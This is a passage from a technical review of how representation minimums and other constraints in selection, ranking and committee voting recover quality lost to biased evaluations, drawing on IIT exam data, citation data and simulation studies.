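| 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1/4 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Near 0 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

So thicker tails increase the loss from bias, but only when the bias is severe. At θ = 1/2, a group B candidate worth 40 is rated at 20 and still gets in easily, and the selector gives group B about 20 of the 100 places even without a minimum. A minimum of 50 brings every figure in the table to 1.00 after rounding.

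Celis and colleagues could not prove this last result. Their method of proof ignores unlikely events, which works when no score can exceed 1 but not when one rare, very high score can make up most of the total. Mehrotra and colleagues later found a proof that covers every continuous distribution of non-negative scores, provided the selector chooses at least some fixed fraction of the candidates. For any target below 1, a near-proportional minimum for each group raises the expected quality ratio above that target once the pool is large enough. The required pool size doesn't depend on θ or on the distribution. Roughly speaking, such a minimum wrongly leaves out few people, and they are the lowest-scoring members of their group in the best selection, so leaving them out can't lower the total quality much.

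### Exam scores and citations

Real scores may not follow a textbook distribution, and the distributions may differ between groups. Celis and colleagues therefore used data from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), a group of prestigious engineering schools. The data were released after a request under India's right-to-information law, and include the gender of 384,977 students and their marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry. About a quarter of the students were women. Women's total marks averaged 21 and men's 31, and the highest total was 424.

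The researchers fitted a curve to each gender's marks and drew pools of 1,000 candidates from the two curves, in which women made up a half, a third or a quarter. They treated the exam mark as the true score and simulated a biased employer by multiplying every woman's mark by a θ of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The employer then filled 100 places under minimums ranging from zero to half the places. The researchers averaged the results of 5,000 trials for each setting, with and without position weights.

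In the published graphs, the biased employer came close to the best possible selection with the right minimum, and minimums up to women's share of the pool generally raised the true total. When θ was 1, a minimum reduced the true total only slightly unless it was very high.

Citations, which have a much thicker tail than exam marks, gave similar results. Celis and colleagues took a database of 47 million papers in computer science, neuroscience and biomedicine, guessed the authors' gender from their first names, and obtained citation totals for about 3.9 million women and 5.1 million men. They then drew pools of 1,000 from a log-normal distribution, which fitted the totals well and has no upper limit. A proof for unbounded scores followed two years later.

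Both experiments show that the proportional minimum still works with realistic distributions, even when the groups differ somewhat. They are not evidence about real evaluators, because the researchers created the bias and applied it equally to every woman, which preserved the order within each group.

### Extra seats for women

In a further simulation, Celis and colleagues dropped the assumption that the exam marks were accurate. Girls in India face more obstacles to schooling than boys, and the paper cites research that students from negatively stereotyped groups score lower on standardised tests than others of equal ability. A woman with the same mark as a man might therefore do better once admitted.

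The IITs had already acted on women's low numbers in 2018 by introducing "supernumerary" seats, which are extra seats for women on courses that admit few of them. According to *Joint Seat Allocation 2018* (2019), a technical report on the admissions algorithm, the rule does not reduce the number of seats available to everyone else. The first year's target was 14% women, so a course with *C* seats that usually admits *f* women would gain *x* extra seats, where *f* + *x* = 0.14(*C* + *x*). A course with 100 seats and 8 women would gain 7 seats, giving it 15 for women and 92 open to all. The target rose to 17% in 2019 and 20% from 2020, according to The Life of Science's *Seven years later* (2025).

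For the simulation, Celis and colleagues assumed 10,000 seats and raised women's marks enough to give both genders the same average. They added 105 to each woman's mark to make the lowest possible mark zero, then multiplied the result by about 1.076 and subtracted 105. A woman with 170 marks, roughly the level needed for admission, thus had a true score of about 191. This is a far milder bias than a θ of 1/2.

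Selection on the uncorrected marks gave women about 10% of the seats. Any minimum from 11% to 19.4% raised the average true score of those admitted, and 15% raised it most. A proportional minimum, about 25%, would have lowered it, probably because the correction equalised the two groups' averages but left men's marks more spread out. Men therefore remained over-represented at the very top, and the IITs admit only about one candidate in forty. A proportional minimum can thus be too high even when two groups have the same average, if their true scores differ in other ways.

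The simulated extra-seats scheme did worse than a minimum, and it lowered the average true score whenever the target was above 10%. This is partly because extra students with below-average scores pull the average down even if they displace nobody. Celis and colleagues also compared the scheme with a constrained selection of the same enlarged size, and it still did worse. They explain that the scheme may put all the women at the end of the list, while their constraint spreads them through it. The order matters in a ranking, but much less in admissions, where everyone on the list gets a seat. They add that the scheme's designers were not trying to maximise the average.

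Under the real scheme, women's share of seats has slightly exceeded the simulation's limit of 19.4%. India's Ministry of Education credits extra seats with raising women's share of enrolment from less than 10% to more than 20%. Women took 19.9% of IIT seats in 2020 and 20.15% in 2025, according to Madhyamam's *Women’s representation at IITs stagnant at 20% despite supernumerary seats* (2025). However, the limit depends on a correction that the researchers assumed rather than measured. If the exam understates women's ability by more than they assumed, a higher minimum would be worthwhile.

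There is some evidence that the exam understates women's ability. The Life of Science reports that women admitted since the scheme began graduate with grades similar to men's, even where they entered with lower exam ranks. If the exam had measured both genders equally well, one would expect these women to have lower grades too. But the average covers all women, including those who would have been admitted without the extra seats, and the article was written by people who work for the project that produced the finding.

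## How many rankings are needed before a constraint works?

A committee that sets the right minimum for group B can still give those places to the wrong people if it has too few ballots to tell the candidates apart. Boehmer and colleagues worked out that avoiding this can take a few dozen ballots or many millions, depending on how the committee counts them.

### Three ways to count a ballot

A score function turns the ballots into one number for each possible committee, and the selector wants the committee with the highest number. Three score functions matter most here:

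- Single non-transferable vote (SNTV): a committee gets one point for every ballot whose first choice is a member.
- Borda: each member gets one point for every candidate ranked below them, so first place on a ballot is worth *m* − 1 points and last place nothing.
- Chamberlin-Courant: each ballot counts only its highest-ranked committee member, who earns the same points as under Borda.

Suppose a ballot ranks 20 candidates and puts the members of a three-person committee in 4th, 9th and 15th place. That ballot gives the committee 0 points under SNTV, 16 + 11 + 5 = 32 under Borda, and 16 under Chamberlin-Courant.

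Under SNTV and Borda, each candidate has their own score, and the committee's score is the sum of its members' scores. Under Chamberlin-Courant, a committee scores well when every evaluator ranks at least one member highly, so a candidate adds little if their supporters already rank another member highly.

Boehmer and colleagues also use the chosen score function to define the goal. They judge a committee by the score it would get from unbiased ballots, divided by the highest score any committee could get from those ballots.

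### Biased ballots

The ballots come from an adaptation of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Each evaluator's impression of a candidate is the candidate's true score multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, with a separate random number for each pair of evaluator and candidate. For members of group B, the evaluator also multiplies the impression by θ. Each ballot ranks the candidates by these impressions.

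The random numbers make a single ballot unreliable. A candidate with a true score of 0.8 finishes ahead of a rival from the same group with a true score of 1 on 40% of ballots. Bias doesn't affect that figure, because θ multiplies both impressions or neither. When two candidates from different groups have equal true scores, each should finish ahead half the time, but at θ = 1/2 the one from group B does so only a quarter of the time.

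### First choices run out

Suppose all the candidates have a true score of 1. Impressions of group A then fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and impressions of group B fall between 0 and θ. If even one member of group A lands above θ, nobody in group B can top the ballot. All of group A lands below θ with probability θ to the power *m*<sub>A</sub>, the number of candidates in group A. In that case all *m* candidates are equally likely to come first. So the probability that anyone from group B tops a ballot is

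(*m*<sub>B</sub> / *m*) × θ<sup>*m*<sub>A</sub></sup>

Under Borda, a member of group B earns half a point on average for each other member of group B and θ/2 for each member of group A, which makes

(*m*<sub>B</sub> − 1)/2 + θ*m*<sub>A</sub>/2

The table compares the two at θ = 1/2.

| Candidates in each group | Ballots topped by anyone in group B | Chance that 100 ballots include no such ballot | Average Borda points for a member of group B, as a share of the maximum |
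|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 64 | 21% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 95% | 37% |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 99.995% | 37% |
| 25 | 1 in 67 million | over 99.999% | 37% |

Each candidate added to group A makes ballots with a first choice from group B rarer by a factor of about θ, because the new candidate may also be ranked above everyone in group B. Borda hardly changes, since a ballot that puts all of group A on top still ranks the members of group B against each other. Boehmer and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast. For a constraint to recover a nearly optimal committee, the number of ballots needed grows exponentially with the number of candidates under some score functions and only polynomially under others.

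The exponential growth is slow if the bias is mild. At θ = 0.9, with ten candidates in each group, a candidate from group B ranks first on 17% of ballots. That is well below the 50% expected without bias, but still often enough to learn from. With 100 candidates in each group, this happens on only about one ballot in 75,000.

SNTV needs exponentially many rankings partly because every evaluator is biased. If one evaluator in ten were unbiased, group B would top at least 5% of the ballots whatever the size of group A, and SNTV would no longer need an exponential number. Boehmer and colleagues allow for such mixtures, and their formula for combining two kinds of evaluator supports the same conclusion. Adding a few unbiased evaluators could therefore help SNTV more than adding many biased ones.

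### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem concerns a greedy algorithm. It first fills group B's ℓ places, each time adding the member who raises the observed score most, and then fills the other places from group A in the same way. For SNTV and Borda, this means taking the highest scorers in each group.

As before, the right ℓ is the number of group B members in the truly best committee. The proportional minimum will be close to this number if unbiased ballots favour neither group. Boehmer and colleagues add that a recommender system could try several values and keep the one users respond to best.

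Three numbers, which together measure what Boehmer and colleagues call "smoothness", determine how well a score function copes with the bias:

- α measures how much evidence a ballot provides. It is the smallest average contribution that any member of the best committee makes to a ballot's score when all the other candidates are already included, divided by the most that a ballot can give one candidate. Under SNTV, this is the chance of topping a ballot. Under Borda, it is the average share of the maximum points.
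- β and γ describe what the bias does to gaps between members of the same group. If one candidate contributes at most β times as much as another on unbiased ballots, they must contribute at most γ times as much on biased ballots.

An example with ten candidates in each group and θ = 1/2 illustrates β and γ. One member of group B has a true score of 0.8, and everyone else has 1. Under Borda, the weaker candidate averages 7.6 points on unbiased ballots and a stronger member of group B averages 9.6, a ratio of 0.792. On biased ballots, their averages fall to 5.6 and 7.1, but the ratio hardly changes, at 0.789.

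The theorem says that the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of ballots satisfies

*n* ≥ 16*k* × log(*m*/δ) / (α × min{ε, 1 − γ})²

A selection succeeds if the committee achieves at least a β − ε fraction of the best possible unbiased score, where ε is a shortfall the selector is willing to accept.

Averages over *n* ballots can be off by about √(*k* × log(*m*/δ) / *n*), as a fraction of the most points a ballot can give one candidate. The factor *k* is there because the bound has to hold for every partial committee that the algorithm might build. On the same scale, the selector has to detect differences as small as α × min{ε, 1 − γ}, and the formula requires these differences to be at least four times the error.

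With that many ballots, each person the algorithm picks is worth at least about β times as much as the person who should have had the place. If the algorithm were about to pick someone worth less than β times as much as a better candidate from the same group, that person would contribute less than γ times as much as the better candidate on the biased ballots. There are enough ballots to reveal this gap, so the algorithm would pick the better candidate instead.

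For ten equally good candidates in each group and θ = 1/2, α is 7/19 under Borda and 1/20,480 under SNTV. Because the formula squares α, it gives a ballot count about 57 million times as large under SNTV as under Borda for the same ε and γ.

The formula requires many ballots even in favourable cases. Choosing 10 people from 50 with 95% certainty takes about 442,000 when α = 0.5 and both ε and 1 − γ are 0.1. The proof uses a constant of 51 where the theorem has 16, and using 51 would roughly triple this number.

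A value of 0.1 for 1 − γ is also optimistic. The general bound for Borda guarantees only that 1 − γ is at least a constant times *m*<sup>−5/2</sup>, according to the paper's summary table, or *m*<sup>−7/2</sup>, according to the lemma behind it. If that constant were 1, even the *m*<sup>−5/2</sup> bound would imply more than a trillion ballots for 50 candidates. A polynomial number of ballots can therefore still be impractically large, although the Borda example above, where the gap barely narrowed, suggests that the bound is far too loose.

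### Errors in the printed bounds

Several values of α can't be right as published. By definition α is a share, so it can't exceed 1, yet the summary table gives it as θ<sup>−2(*m*−1)</sup> for SNTV and Chamberlin-Courant and θ<sup>−2</sup> for Borda. These look like values of 1/α², the factor that α contributes to the number of ballots. The definition also requires α to be at least as large as the contributions it measures, but the proofs need it to be no larger.

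The exponent matters more in practice. In the table it depends on the total number of candidates, but it should depend on the size of group A, as it does in the supporting lemma. (The lemma has *m*<sub>A</sub> − 1, and the exact calculation for equal candidates gives *m*<sub>A</sub>.) If 10 of 100 candidates belong to group A and θ is 1/2, group B tops about one ballot in 1,100. An exponent of *m* − 1 would replace 1,100 with a 30-digit number. SNTV is therefore much less of a problem when the favoured group is small, however many candidates there are.

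The factor θ<sup>−2</sup> for Borda is also pessimistic, because members of group B still earn points against each other even as θ approaches 0. With ten equal candidates in each group, α never falls below 4.5/19, or about 0.24.

### When there are too few ballots

The theorem gives a number of ballots that is enough. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that, below a certain number, no minimum can rescue the selection. Their impossibility theorem uses two quantities:

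- τ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest score above zero that a ballot can give a single candidate.
- ζ is the highest average score that any member of group B gets from a biased ballot.

The theorem assumes that ζ is less than τ<sub>min</sub>, that the committee is small compared with group B, and that *n* is much smaller than τ<sub>min</sub> / (*m*ζ). The proof is short:

1. A candidate who gets anything from a ballot gets at least τ<sub>min</sub>. Since no member of group B averages more than ζ, the chance that a given member gets anything from a given ballot is at most ζ / τ<sub>min</sub>.
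2. There are *n* ballots and at most *m* members of group B, so the chance that anyone in group B gets anything at all is at most *nm*ζ / τ<sub>min</sub>. By assumption, this is close to zero.
3. All of group B therefore almost certainly ties on zero. The minimum forces the selector to take ℓ of them, but every choice of ℓ gives the same observed total, so the selector can only pick at random.
4. Because group B is much larger than the committee, few of the people picked will belong to the best committee. The result is about as good as if group B's best members had never applied.

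The last step of the published proof is slightly imprecise. If the committee is small compared with group B, only a small share of the random picks are correct. To rule out any correct picks, *k*² would have to be small compared with group B. The difference hardly affects the conclusion.

The loss can be large. Suppose the best committee has five members from each group, all with a true score of 1, and everyone else has 0.5. On unbiased ballots, those ten people get more than 99.9% of first choices. Without a minimum, a biased selector using SNTV picks the five from group A and fills the other places with weaker members of group A, which gives about half the best possible score. Reserving five places for group B replaces those weaker members with people drawn at random from a large group, most of whom are just as weak. The constraint changes who gets in, but the total stays at about half.

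The theorem applies directly to SNTV, because τ<sub>min</sub> is 1 and ζ is tiny. Boehmer and colleagues also apply it to Chamberlin-Courant and Borda, but the condition ζ < τ<sub>min</sub> can easily fail under those rules. Both have a smallest positive score of 1 point for a single candidate, yet with ten equal candidates in each group and θ = 1/2, a member of group B averages 7 points. The first step of the proof then fails, because group B could score on every ballot.

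The published lower bound for Chamberlin-Courant therefore has no proof in such cases, and there is reason to doubt it. The greedy algorithm starts with an empty committee, so each candidate's contribution to the first pick is their Borda score. The next few picks depend on how often a candidate from group B ranks above the group B members already chosen, and θ does not affect how often this happens. With this algorithm, Chamberlin-Courant should therefore behave more like Borda than like SNTV.

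The result is different if the selector searches for the best committee as a whole. A member of group B then counts only on ballots where they beat every committee member from group A. With five equal members from each group and θ = 1/2, someone in group B does this on one ballot in 64. The difficulty grows with the number of committee places group A holds, which is usually far smaller than its number of candidates.

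Without bias, a moderate sample of voters is enough to choose a good committee. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, considers ballots on which voters list the candidates they approve of. One version of Chamberlin-Courant scores a committee by the number of voters who approve of at least one member. Approximating the best possible score requires a sample that grows with the fifth power of the committee's size, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Finding a committee that represents every sufficiently large and united group of voters requires a sample that grows a little more slowly, with roughly the fourth power of the committee's size.

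### What the ballots still contain

The impossibility theorem applies to a selector who maximises the chosen score on the biased ballots. Counting the same ballots another way can avoid the problem entirely. This follows from Boehmer and colleagues' model, though they do not make the argument themselves.

Suppose the selector takes each full ballot, crosses out group A, and counts who comes first among those who remain. All the remaining impressions carry the same factor θ, so the bias doesn't change who comes first among them. Members of group B with higher true scores come first more often, both within their group and overall, so with enough ballots this count identifies the members whom unbiased SNTV would have chosen.

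In the earlier example, each group has ten candidates, with one member of group B at 0.8 and everyone else at 1. Under ordinary SNTV with θ = 1/2, there is about a 95% chance that 100 ballots contain no first choice from group B. If the selector instead counts first places within group B, the same ballots give each stronger member about 11 on average and the weaker member about one.

The need for exponentially many rankings therefore comes from discarding most of each ballot. A committee that has already collected full rankings can avoid it by counting the two groups separately. If evaluators were asked only for their first choice, no method of counting can recover the information about group B, because it was never collected.

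Separate counts rely on the assumption that the bias affects all members of group B in the same way. A second model from Boehmer and colleagues drops that assumption. It starts with an unbiased ballot and repeatedly swaps a member of group B with a lower-ranked member of group A. A parameter φ between 0 and 1 sets how far apart the swapped candidates tend to be. When φ is near 0, almost all swaps are between neighbours.

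These swaps can change the order within group B. If a ballot reads B1, B2, A1, swapping the first and last names gives A1, B2, B1, which puts B1 behind B2 when B1 should be ahead. If such swaps are common enough, even unlimited ballots may show two members of group B in the wrong order. The theorem reflects this through β, which falls further below 1 as the swaps increase. However, this model has no exponential penalty for SNTV when the swaps are few and mostly local, because a candidate who often came first will still often come first.

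### Fifty candidates for ten places

Boehmer and colleagues simulated the swap model with 50 candidates split randomly into two equal groups, 10 places to fill, and 25, 50 or 100 ballots. They drew the unbiased ballots from four standard models of voting. In the first, every ranking is equally likely. In the second, ballots scatter around a common ranking. In the third, later ballots tend to copy earlier ones. In the fourth, voters and candidates have positions on a line, and voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. The number of swaps ranged from zero to the number of pairs in which a group B candidate was ahead of a group A candidate.

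With a representation constraint, Borda recovered more than 99% of the best possible unbiased score in every simulation. SNTV recovered as little as 75% and did better with more ballots.

Borda needed only 25 ballots to do this, whereas the theorem's formula gives hundreds of thousands for a case of the same size. The formula covers the worst case for every score function that meets its conditions, so it is a poor guide to how many evaluators a real committee should recruit and is more useful for comparing score functions.

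The paper's results on swaps also don't cover the simulations. Those results require φ to be less than one divided by the number of swaps, and the simulations use φ = 0.5. A random ballot with 25 candidates in each group has about 312 pairs with group B ahead, so even a tenth of the maximum number of swaps is about 31, which would require φ to be below about 0.03. The theory therefore doesn't explain Borda's good experimental results at high levels of bias.

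Part of Borda's lead comes from its scale. With 25 ballots and every ranking equally likely, a committee chosen at random gets about 86% of the best possible Borda score on average, but only about a third of the best possible SNTV score. A Borda result of 99% is still much better than chance, but it doesn't mean that the committee contained 99% of the right people.

### Rankings that stay close to the ballots

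Some selectors want a full ranking instead of a committee. Fair rank aggregation means finding the ranking closest to the ballots among those that give each group a minimum, and usually a maximum, share of the top *k* places. The most common measure of closeness is the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders.

Finding the closest ranking is NP-hard even without a constraint, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) proves that the constrained problem is NP-hard with just two ballots, a case that is easy without a constraint. Adjusting a single ranking to meet the quotas is much simpler. Ando and Yokoi give a fast, exact method that also handles several prefixes at once and quotas for groups within groups.

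Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. One simple method adjusts each ballot to satisfy the constraint and then chooses the adjusted ballot with the smallest total distance to all the originals. Its total distance can be up to three times the minimum, and the result depends heavily on one voter. *Improved Rank Aggregation Under Fairness Constraint* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2025) reduced the factor to just over 2, and the rankings in its experiments were almost always close to optimal.

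Their algorithm first selects the members of the top *k*. For each candidate, it calculates the average number of others ranked above them across the ballots. It fills each group's minimum with the members who have the lowest averages, then fills the remaining places in the same order, skipping anyone whose group has reached its maximum. A lower average means more Borda points, so this step is Borda with a representation constraint. It should work well under a uniform markdown for the same reasons.

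The Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each candidate moves, is easier to work with. *Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient method guaranteed to find the best constrained top *k* under this measure. For a ranking of all the candidates, it lowers the approximation factor from 3 to 2.

All these guarantees concern the distance to the ballots as cast, and those ballots may be biased. To correct the bias, a selector also needs an argument, like the one for Borda, that the method ranks the members of each group correctly.

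### Who gets compared

Ranking 50 people is hard for an evaluator. Many hiring platforms and online services instead show two candidates at a time and build a ranking from the results. The choice of which candidates to compare can affect one group more than the other. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this choice can distort a ranking even when the evaluators are unbiased, because some candidates may rarely be compared.

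*Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2026) tested this in simulations. Two groups had the same distribution of skill, but evaluators perceived one group as less skilled than it was. The researchers chose candidates for comparison in three ways: at random, with three times as many from the disadvantaged group, or favoring those already near the top. They rebuilt the ranking with several standard methods and compared the results with the true order.

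Random selection and oversampling had little effect on how accurately each group was ranked relative to the other. Favouring candidates near the top made the ranking less accurate for the disadvantaged group. Bias had pushed its members down, so they got fewer further comparisons, leaving less evidence for ranking them.

Oversampling sometimes appeared to help because it raised the disadvantaged group's visibility at the top of the ranking, but one method did this by pushing the group's members towards both ends. Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on the effect, which fades as more comparisons are made.

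A representation constraint worked better. The researchers used FA\*IR, which reorders a finished ranking so that the top contains enough members of the protected group. This greatly reduced the overall error, and combining FA\*IR with a ranking method based on neural networks gave the most accurate results. The best setting for the protected group's share was above one half, even though the groups were equal in size. This is probably because FA\*IR allows shortfalls that chance could explain, so a setting of one half enforces somewhat less than half.

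When candidates near the top were compared more often, however, FA\*IR did not close the gap in accuracy between the groups. It moved members of the disadvantaged group up the ranking but couldn't supply the comparisons needed to show which of them deserved to move. An organisation in this position needs to compare more members of that group as well as reserve places for them.

The study's only real data are about age. Crowdworkers had looked at pairs of photographs, mostly of actors, and picked the older person. After correcting the labels and matching the sexes by age, Ahnert and colleagues had 2,403 photographs of each sex. The workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. The standard methods put too many men at the top of the age ranking and ranked women less accurately.

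The bias was much smaller than in the simulations. One correction, a version of Google's PageRank algorithm that divides importance equally between the groups, had worked well in the simulations but now put too many women at the top and made the ranking less accurate overall. The researchers could not test FA\*IR on these photographs because the available software handles at most 400 candidates.

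## When is a minimum for each group not enough?

A proportional minimum recovers nearly everything lost to a uniform markdown when candidates belong to at most one biased group, each person's contribution doesn't depend on who else gets in, and one selector fills all the places. If any of these conditions fails, a selection can meet the minimum for each group and still be poor. More ballots would not help, because the minimum would still allow those poor selections.

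### People who belong to two groups

A candidate may face bias both as a woman and as a Black applicant. Mehrotra and colleagues model this with two overlapping groups, B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>, whose bias factors multiply. If θ<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and θ<sub>2</sub> is 0.8, the selector multiplies the score of someone in both groups by 0.72. The groups divide the candidates into four intersections: people in neither group, in B<sub>1</sub> only, in B<sub>2</sub> only, and in both. Separate minimums set how many people must come from B<sub>1</sub> and from B<sub>2</sub>, but not how many must come from each intersection.

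Suppose two places are left for four borderline candidates, one from each intersection, who all have a true score of 0.5. If both bias factors are 1/2, the observed scores are 0.5 for the candidate in neither group, 0.25 for each of the two in only one group, and 0.125 for the candidate in both. The two single-group candidates have an observed total of 0.5, and the other two have 0.625. Either pair adds one member of B<sub>1</sub> and one member of B<sub>2</sub>, so the two pairs count equally toward the minimums, and the selector takes the one with the higher observed total.

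If the borderline candidates all have a true score of *t*, this exchange raises the observed total by

*t* × (1 − θ<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − θ<sub>2</sub>)

which is positive whenever both groups face bias. The selector therefore keeps making such exchanges after they have begun to lower the true total, and ends up with too many people from both groups and from neither. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that with uniform scores and a large enough pool, no pair of separate minimums can bring the quality ratio to 1. If every intersection holds more than a share ρ of the candidates, and the selector takes a share of the pool between η and 1 − η, then

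quality ratio ≤ 1 − ((ρ/3) × min{η, 1 − η} × (1 − θ<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − θ<sub>2</sub>))²

The pool size doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger pool can't remove the loss. But the formula is a poor guide to how big the loss is. For four equal intersections, half the candidates selected and extreme bias, it allows a ratio of 0.998, while the true limit is 8/9.

### Where 8/9 comes from

In one example, 1,200 candidates, 300 in each intersection, compete for 600 places. True scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and both bias factors are equal and close to zero. The best selection takes the top 150 from each intersection. Their true scores average 0.75 and total 450.

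The biased selector ranks nearly everyone in neither group above everyone else, so it takes all 300 of those people, including the ones with true scores near zero. Their true scores average 0.5 and add 150 to the total. The other 300 places go to people the selector undervalues, and among them it ranks members of only one group above members of both.

With a minimum of 200 for each group, filling both minimums with single-group candidates would take 400 places, but only 300 are left. Each person who belongs to both groups counts towards both minimums and saves a place, so the selector takes 100 of them and 100 from each single-group intersection. The top 100 of the 300 people in each intersection average 0.833, so these 300 selected people contribute 250. The total is 400, which is 8/9 of 450. In general this minimum is *m*/6 for each group. It works better than slightly lower or higher minimums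 because it spreads the remaining places evenly over the three undervalued intersections.

| Minimum | Neither group | B<sub>1</sub> only | B<sub>2</sub> only | Both groups | True total | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 375 | 0.83 |
| 200 for each group | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.89 |
| 300 for each group | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0.67 |
| 400 for each group | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 0.89 |
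| 150 for each intersection | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 450 | 1.00 |

The third row shows the proportional minimum, since each group makes up half the pool. It does worse than no minimum. The selector can meet both minimums with the 300 people who belong to both groups, and it takes all of them regardless of merit because that leaves the most room for people in neither group.

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that no pair of minimums can beat 8/9 in this case as the bias becomes extreme. Their proof gives 2/3 as the best ratio for two minimums above *m*/4, but the fourth row shows that it is 8/9, which leaves the limit unchanged. They conjecture that 8/9 is the lowest possible value of this limit with uniform scores, and they leave open whether other distributions or more groups would lower it.

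Moderate bias lowers quality far less. With both factors at 1/2, the same pool gives a quality ratio of 0.92 with no minimum and 0.996 with the proportional minimum for each group. The proportional minimum is worse than no minimum only when both factors are below about 0.1. An organisation with ordinary levels of bias would therefore gain little quality from minimums for intersections, at least if scores are roughly uniform and it selects about half its applicants.

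### How two biases combine

The loss depends on how the two penalties combine. If members of each group receive a fixed deduction, and someone in both groups receives the sum of the two, the selector gains nothing from the exchange between pairs. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that proportional minimums for each group are enough in this case.

The exchange can also work against people in both groups. Suppose the bias factor is 0.8 for people in only one group and 0.5 for people in both. Two borderline single-group candidates then appear to be worth 1.6*t* together, while a borderline pair with one candidate in both groups and one in neither appears to be worth 1.5*t*. The selector therefore meets the minimums with single-group candidates and passes over strong candidates who belong to both groups. There is some evidence of bias that neither attribute explains alone. Mehrotra and colleagues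 cite a study of Swedish postdoctoral fellowships in which women with no connection to the evaluation committee scored significantly lower than both connected women and unconnected men.

### A minimum for every intersection

Near-proportional minimums for each intersection solve the problem no matter how the penalties combine, as long as the selector ranks people correctly within each intersection. Each intersection then behaves like a single biased group, so the earlier recovery theorem applies.

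Small intersections make this harder in practice. The number of people from an intersection who belong in the best selection varies by chance, and the variation is proportionally larger when the intersection is small. Mehrotra and colleagues compensate by moving a few places from large intersections to small ones. With *g* overlapping groups and a tolerated shortfall of ε, an intersection with *m*<sub>σ</sub> members gets

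*k* × (1 − ε) × *m*<sub>σ</sub> / *m* + *k* × ε / 2<sup>*g*</sup>

places, or all its members if that is fewer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates belong to both of two groups and there are 400 places. Their proportional share is 8, but with ε = 0.05 the formula gives them about 13. The thirteenth-best of 20 people may well be weaker than someone who just missed a place elsewhere. This hardly affects the total, but the people involved would notice. The minimums also add up to *k*, so the selector has no say in how many places each intersection gets.

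The number of intersections doubles with every group added, so five groups make 32 and ten make 1,024, and many of these have too few members to be allotted a whole place. Organisations may also lack the figures to set minimums for intersections, since bodies such as the US Census Bureau mostly report by race or by gender and not by both. Computing with these minimums is feasible because at most *m* intersections have any members. Separate minimums for each group are harder to handle when many groups overlap, because even checking whether a selection can satisfy them all is NP-hard.

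### When variety matters

So far a selection has been worth the sum of its members' scores. A playlist is different, because a tenth song in the same style adds less than the first. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023), in *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, study selections of this kind. Each item has a score for each of several attributes, such as genres, and the value of a selection S is

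F(S) = *g*<sub>1</sub>(total score on attribute 1) + *g*<sub>2</sub>(total score on attribute 2) + …

Every *g* rises with the total but never becomes steeper. In a test on Amazon Music, for example, researchers used log(1 + total) as the *g* for each genre. Functions like F are called submodular, which means that an item adds no more to a selection than it would to a smaller part of that selection.

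Bias that marks down group B's items uniformly still leaves them in the right order within a genre, but here it also makes the selector underestimate how much of that genre the selection already contains. The selector may then keep adding items from that genre long after users have had enough of it.

An example with two categories of 100 items each shows how bad this can get. Every item has a true score of 1, and there are 100 places. In the first category, each point of score adds 1 to the selection's value. In the second, each of the first 2 points adds 2, and further points add almost nothing. The best selection takes 98 items from the first category and two from the second, for a value of 98 + 4 = 102.

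Suppose all but one item in each category belong to group B, and θ is 0.01. Even 99 group B items from the second category seem to add up to only 0.99 points, so the category still appears to have room. Each of these items appears to add 0.02 points, compared with 0.01 for a group B item from the first category. The selector therefore fills nearly every place from the second category, which is the wrong one, and the result is worth 4 or 5 points out of a possible 102. No minimum for group B can help, because the selection already has the right number of group B items, which fill at least 98 of the 100 places anyway.

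Mehrotra and Vishnoi's worst-case theorem says that for any fixed limits on the groups' shares of the places, including equal or proportional shares, and any fraction ε above zero, there is a value function of the form above, a set of scores, a pair of group sizes and a level of bias for which the constrained selector almost certainly gets less than ε of the best possible value. (Two cases of the published proof assume a best value larger than their own functions can reach, but examples like the one above establish the same result.) The theorem covers only limits fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out working out the limits from the data.

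### Taking the constraint from the data

Mehrotra and Vishnoi's own algorithm works out the limits in this way. It assumes that group A's scores are unbiased, that each item belongs to one category, and that group membership has nothing to do with true scores. It then proceeds in two steps:

1. It looks only at group A and scales up that group's scores to stand in for the whole pool. It gives every category a few places to begin with, then keeps adding the group A item that raises the scaled value most, until group A has its proportional share of the places. The mix of categories in this small selection serves as an estimate of the right mix for the full one.
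2. It divides all the places among the categories according to that mix. Within each category, it gives each group a proportional share and takes the group's highest scorers.

The result is a minimum for each combination of group and category. The first step avoids the mistake in the example because it never uses a biased score to compare categories. That step would go wrong if group A's items were unusually strong in some categories, because group A's mix of categories would then be a poor guide to the pool's.

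The algorithm comes as close as desired to the best possible value if there are enough places, but the proof requires a very large number of them. The required number grows with the eighth power of the number of categories and the tenth power of one divided by the smallest group's share. For three categories, two equal groups, scores between 0.5 and 2 and a tolerated loss of 10%, the formula gives about a trillion places, before including its unspecified constant and logarithmic factors.

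Simulations suggest that far fewer places, such as 50, are enough. Mehrotra and Vishnoi generated pools of 250 songs and scored playlists with functions modelled on those of Spotify and Amazon Music. The algorithm achieved more than 95% of the unbiased value even with θ close to zero, whereas a selector with no constraint lost up to 15%. One of the two set-ups broke the rule that each item has only one category. But the reported results don't include a simple proportional minimum, so they don't show how much the extra step adds.

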